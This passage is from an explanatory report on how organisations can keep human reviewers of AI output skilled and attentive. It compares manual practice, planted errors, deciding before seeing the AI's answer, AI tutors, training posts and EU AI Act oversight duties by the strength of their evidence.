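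People who sometimes do a job by hand will probably lose less of the skill. The World Economic Forum article recommends that office workers practise without AI, "just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot". Pilots have to practise manual flying in simulators, but American and European regulators don't require them to practise it on ordinary flights.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines to identify suitable moments for manual flying on ordinary flights, so that every pilot stays fully capable of it. This advice is not binding, but the law requires airlines to train pilots in manual flying, managing automation and monitoring. Since 2019, that training has had to include flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings and recovering from a full stall, the two problems that the crew of Air France 447 failed to handle.

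The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), it encourages manual practice in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights, but asks airlines to consider weather, traffic, workload and the crew's experience. Some European airlines tell pilots to use full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage them to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA does not think the concern currently justifies a binding directive.

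The main evidence for manual practice is that pilots who had recently flown by hand flew more accurately. Nobody has randomly assigned airlines to different policies, but researchers could use the flight data airlines already collect to compare the policies EASA describes.

Manual flying also mostly exercises hand-eye skills, whereas overseeing AI depends more on following a process and diagnosing faults. In its recommendations to the FAA, an industry group overstates the findings of Casner and colleagues by citing their study as showing that such mental skills erode quickly without practice.

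A 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy used a task closer to oversight. Participants in a flight simulation monitored an automated engine system while doing two other tasks, and caught few of its failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then ran the engine task themselves for ten minutes, and caught significantly more failures after handing it back to the computer. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the practice probably restored their attention. Reviewers may therefore benefit from doing some of the work themselves even if their skills are intact.

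The main drawback of practicing without AI is lost output. If AI doubles what a programmer can produce, working without it one day in ten lowers output by 5%. If AI makes the programmer five times as productive, the loss is 8%. The loss can never exceed 10%, the share of time spent on practice, but a company may still object if its competitors don't do the same.

In medicine, AI-free sessions are still mostly a proposal. Tsim and colleagues suggest sorting trainees' tasks into four groups: tasks AI can do outright, tasks it can support while the trainee stays in charge, tasks where it can work as a partner to someone already competent, and "non-negotiable" tasks that the trainee does with a human expert instead of AI. Nobody has tested whether this sorting produces better doctors. The sorting also relies on trainees knowing their own limits, but in one study that Tsim and colleagues cite,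 95–98% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated their performance, so a supervisor would probably have to do much of it.

Patients could reasonably object to AI-free sessions. At the detection rates in the combined colonoscopy trials, a doctor who did one colonoscopy in ten without AI would miss an adenoma in about eight more patients per thousand. Many of these growths would be small, but a hospital would still be giving some patients a worse examination to protect the care of future patients.

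Doctors can often avoid this trade-off. A radiologist can read a scan unaided and then switch on the AI, so the patient benefits from both. In colonoscopy, the software could hide its marks until the doctor has inspected a stretch of bowel. This would take longer, because the doctor would sometimes have to go back. Where this isn't practical, doctors can practise on recordings.

### Simulators and unaided tests

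In 1998, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles on how people's skills changed when they stopped using them. Performance hardly changed immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice it fell by 1.4 standard deviations. If performance is normally distributed, that would put the average person below about 92% of newly trained people. Mental skills faded more than physical ones. Experts with decades of experience may lose less than people who have just finished a course, and people who supervise a task still have some contact with it.

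Short, frequent practice works better than an annual refresher. Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned hospital staff to practise CPR every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. After a year, 58% of the monthly group performed it excellently, compared with 26%, 21% and 15% of the other groups, respectively. This is strong evidence about a brief physical procedure, but diagnosing a fault in a large program may need longer sessions at different intervals.

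Varied practice may also help people handle surprises. Landman and colleagues (2018) trained two groups of ten pilots on the same simulator scenarios, but varied them unpredictably for only one group. That group coped better with a later surprise. The groups were small, but the result supports Casner and colleagues' suspicion that rehearsing a few familiar failures does not prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones. A law firm could vary its training by giving staff old contracts with different hidden flaws each time.

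Periodic tests without AI can show whether the practice is working. Self-assessment cannot replace them. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 80 teams in realistic patient simulations, in which teachers rated students' diagnostic accuracy between 23% and 74%, while the students' confidence ranged from 71% to 86%. Discussing the case as a team narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Tests can also strengthen memory. In a 2006 experiment, Roediger and Karpicke had students read a passage and then either reread it or try to recall it. A week later, those who had tried to recall it remembered 56% of the material, compared with 42% for those who had reread it.

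Practice and tests mainly address deskilling. Tests can also reveal never-skilling, but a refresher cannot cure it.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's have to think about the case themselves. Their employer also gets a record of how often they disagree with the AI and who turns out to be right. Committing first mainly addresses automation bias. It should also help reviewers maintain their skills, since they keep doing the work, but researchers would need to follow them for months to find out whether it does.

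Changing how AI advice is presented can reduce people's reliance on it when it is wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to decide before seeing the advice, others had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. They helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

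Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. Committing to an answer first can therefore make people resist correct advice as well as wrong advice, and a hospital would need to check that its radiologists were rejecting more of the wrong advice than the right. The extra step did not lengthen the task, which weakens a common objection to it.

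Users often dislike such friction. People in the Buçinca experiment gave their lowest ratings to the designs that did most to reduce overreliance, and Mitchell and colleagues accept that user satisfaction is therefore in tension with good oversight. A company that sells a chatbot to the public has little reason to add steps its customers dislike. An employer can require the extra step, as hospitals do with surgical checklists, but staff who face it 200 times a day will probably start entering anything that lets them continue. The extra step is more likely to work if employers reserve it for decisions with serious consequences.

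### Planted errors

An employer can hide known errors in the AI's work to test whether reviewers are still checking it. Airports have long done something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners afterwards whether they caught them.

Planted errors can also make people better at finding real ones. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for an object missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained it, but 30% of the time when only 1% did. People reviewing an AI system that is right 99% of the time are in much the same position. In a 2007 follow-up, several attempts to make searchers less ready to answer "nothing there" failed, but brief retraining with many targets and immediate feedback worked, and the benefit carried over to periods when targets were rare.

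These experiments involved looking for objects, so reviewers of legal arguments or computer code may respond differently. Planted errors would also be slow to reveal a decline in one reviewer's skill. Suppose a competent reviewer catches 80% of planted errors and the employer wants an 80% chance of noticing if that falls to 60%. By a standard statistical calculation, the employer would need about 36 planted errors, which would take roughly eight months at one a week. Pooling a team's results would be faster but would not show which member needed help.

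Employers who test reviewers by planting errors in AI output have to count false alarms as well, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. They also need a reliable way to remove the errors afterwards, especially from medical records. Inventing errors that resemble the AI's real mistakes takes expertise. If the planted errors are all obvious, reviewers could score well while missing subtle mistakes.

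### AI tools that teach

Schools and employers can try to prevent never-skilling by giving learners AI tools that make them do the thinking. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish trial did no measurable harm, but students learned no more with it than by practising alone. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that 194 physics students at Harvard learned about twice as much, in less time, with a carefully designed AI tutor as in a class built around group problem-solving. But the researchers tested them straight after each lesson, so the result does not show how much they would remember, or whether they could later catch an AI's mistakes.

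Tools that explain their answers can also teach falsehoods. Tsim and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical students diagnosed less accurately with misleading AI explanations than with no explanation, and their confidence no longer reflected whether they were right. Learners therefore also need practice in judging AI output. In PISA, daily AI users who regularly practised this in lessons scored higher in science, but the lessons may not have been the cause.

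Training in AI lags well behind its use. In a survey that Tsim and colleagues cite, 85.5% of graduate medical trainees used AI tools, but 97.1% had received no formal instruction in them. Building an AI tutor costs much less than employing a teacher. It is harder to stop students who want an answer from opening an ordinary chatbot instead, so schools still need supervised work without chatbots.

### Paid posts kept for training

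Employers can also keep junior posts so that newcomers can learn, even when AI could do the work more cheaply. This addresses never-skilling more directly than any tool, because trainees work on real cases and get feedback from an experienced colleague.

A firm has good reason to hesitate before hiring trainees. If a trainee costs $100,000 a year and does work that AI would do for $30,000, the firm spends an extra $350,000 over five years. If half its trainees then leave for competitors, it has spent an extra $700,000 for each expert it keeps, while the competitors have paid nothing to train the people they hire.

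Firms can discourage staff from leaving by requiring those who leave early to repay part of the cost of their training. Hoffman and Burks (2017) found that such contracts reduced resignations at a large American trucking company and made training more profitable. But the contracts left the drivers worse off, and they give a firm no reason to train staff if it sees no value in training.

Governments or whole professions could share the cost of training instead. The United States already does this for doctors, spending more than $16 billion of federal and state money on hospital training posts in 2015. This shows that a country can fund training on a large scale when it regards a profession as essential, but nobody has tested whether subsidised posts would produce good AI evaluators. A subsidy could also pay for juniors who spend the day approving AI output. To avoid this, the funder could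 require a set amount of unaided work and supervision, as medical training programmes do for operations.

### The inventory of Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi

Several of these ideas appear in a list of 23 measures that Mitchell and colleagues compiled from research on automation, psychology and software design. They divide the measures into six categories and say whether the developer of an AI agent or the organisation using it should introduce each one. Only two are new proposals. For most of the others, they cite earlier work without reporting how well the measure performed, so a citation in the list does not mean that a measure has been proven to work.

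| Category | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Deciding before seeing the AI's answer; choosing whether to see it; answering "what evidence would change your mind?"; verifying before a serious step | Experiments with AI advice support the first two. The others are largely proposals for agents. |
| Decision design | Limits on what an agent may do alone; reviewing related actions together; automatic checks; clearer displays | Automatic checks work where someone can specify the right result. The rest are largely proposals for agents. |
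| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times and disagreements; planted errors; later audits | Experiments on visual search support planted errors. Both new proposals belong to this category. |
| Training and exercises | Work without AI; practice in judging AI output; learning to notice one's own lapses | Trials outside AI support regular skill practice. Explaining automation bias has had limited effects. |
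| Workload and scheduling | Breaks; rotation between tasks; shared shifts | Laboratory experiments support breaks and short periods of manual control. |
| Role design | Reviewers with the right expertise; independence from those who benefit; rewards for careful checking | A field experiment with pollution auditors supports independence. |

One of two new proposals is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires, which might reveal the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear. Either could produce false alarms. For example, a reviewer may ask fewer questions because the work has improved.

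The evidence for breaks goes back to Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, in which people whose attention had lapsed while watching for rare signals recovered after a rest. To test auditor independence, Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Some were instead assigned a random auditor, paid from a common fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. This is encouraging for independent audits of AI companies, but the changes made auditors more honest, and an honest auditor may still not understand the AI system.

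Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining measures, because some keep working when the reviewer's judgement has declined. A tired reviewer may skip a question on the screen, but a manager can still schedule a break or plant a test error. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and employers may use the data to judge performance. Staff would then have a reason to improve their figures rather than their checking. For instance, if a company rewards long review times, people can leave a document open while they do something else.

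### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. From February 2025, Article 4 required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), weakened that duty from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now support the development of AI literacy but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Legislators said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies.

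*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says organisations need no particular course or certificate but recommends that they keep records of what they do. Even excellent AI literacy would not make someone a competent evaluator in a specialised field. A radiologist, for example, can learn how AI tools fail without becoming any better at reading scans.

Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education or medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires the companies that supply these systems to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training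 and authority, as well as the necessary support".

The 2026 amendments postponed both articles without changing their wording, so neither applies yet as of December 2026. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives businesses time to work with technical standards, many of which are unfinished, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

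Even then, the Act will not require anyone to prove that an overseer can catch errors. It does not define the necessary competence or require practice without AI. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that the duty to make overseers aware of their bias is hard to enforce, and that focusing on suppliers neglects the working conditions that encourage that bias. Awareness alone may also do little, as Skitka's experiment with students suggested.

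When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Adding a second person did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment, but those pairs worked together. Separate checks may work better if neither person knows what the other has decided.

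Even a competent reviewer can also be unable to overrule the system. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for harm without the power to prevent it. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Accounts of the system attributed this to lack of time, fear of managers and a belief that the software was objective. The low rate does not prove that staff missed errors, since the software could have been right, but a clerk without time to examine a case has no real power to correct the result.

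The World Economic Forum article therefore says the law should require reviewers to show that they can override the AI, not just be present. Planted errors could test this. A regulator could ask a hospital what share of the errors its reviewers caught, how many correct results they rejected, and whether managers let the reviewers' decisions stand. This would cost more than checking training records, but it would test whether reviewers can override the AI in practice.

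### How the evidence compares

The ranking below reflects how well researchers have tested each response for its stated purpose. Strong evidence from another field may still transfer poorly to AI.

| Response | Main problem it addresses | Strength of evidence | Source of the evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, frequent practice in simulators or on past cases | Deskilling | Strong for specific skills | Randomised trial in resuscitation; many skill-retention studies | Staff time and realistic cases |
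| Planted errors with feedback | Automation bias and inattention | Fairly strong for visual search | Laboratory experiments outside AI | Surveillance and expert time |
| Independent auditors with rechecks | Biased or dishonest review | Fairly strong for honesty, none for skill | Field experiment on pollution | Central funding |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Automation bias | Moderate and mixed | Experiments with AI advice | Friction and rejection of good advice |
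| AI tools designed to teach | Never-skilling | Moderate and mixed, mostly short-term | Randomised trials with AI tutors | Supervision to prevent shortcuts |
| Regular work without the machine | Deskilling and inattention | Moderate in aviation, weak in medicine | Pilot studies and one flight-simulation experiment | Lower output or a worse service |
| Paid posts kept for training | Never-skilling | Weak and indirect | Medical training and labour economics | High, with benefits shared by competitors |
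| Legal duties of competence and authority | Reviewers without skill or power | None yet for the EU duties | Not yet in application | Compliance work |
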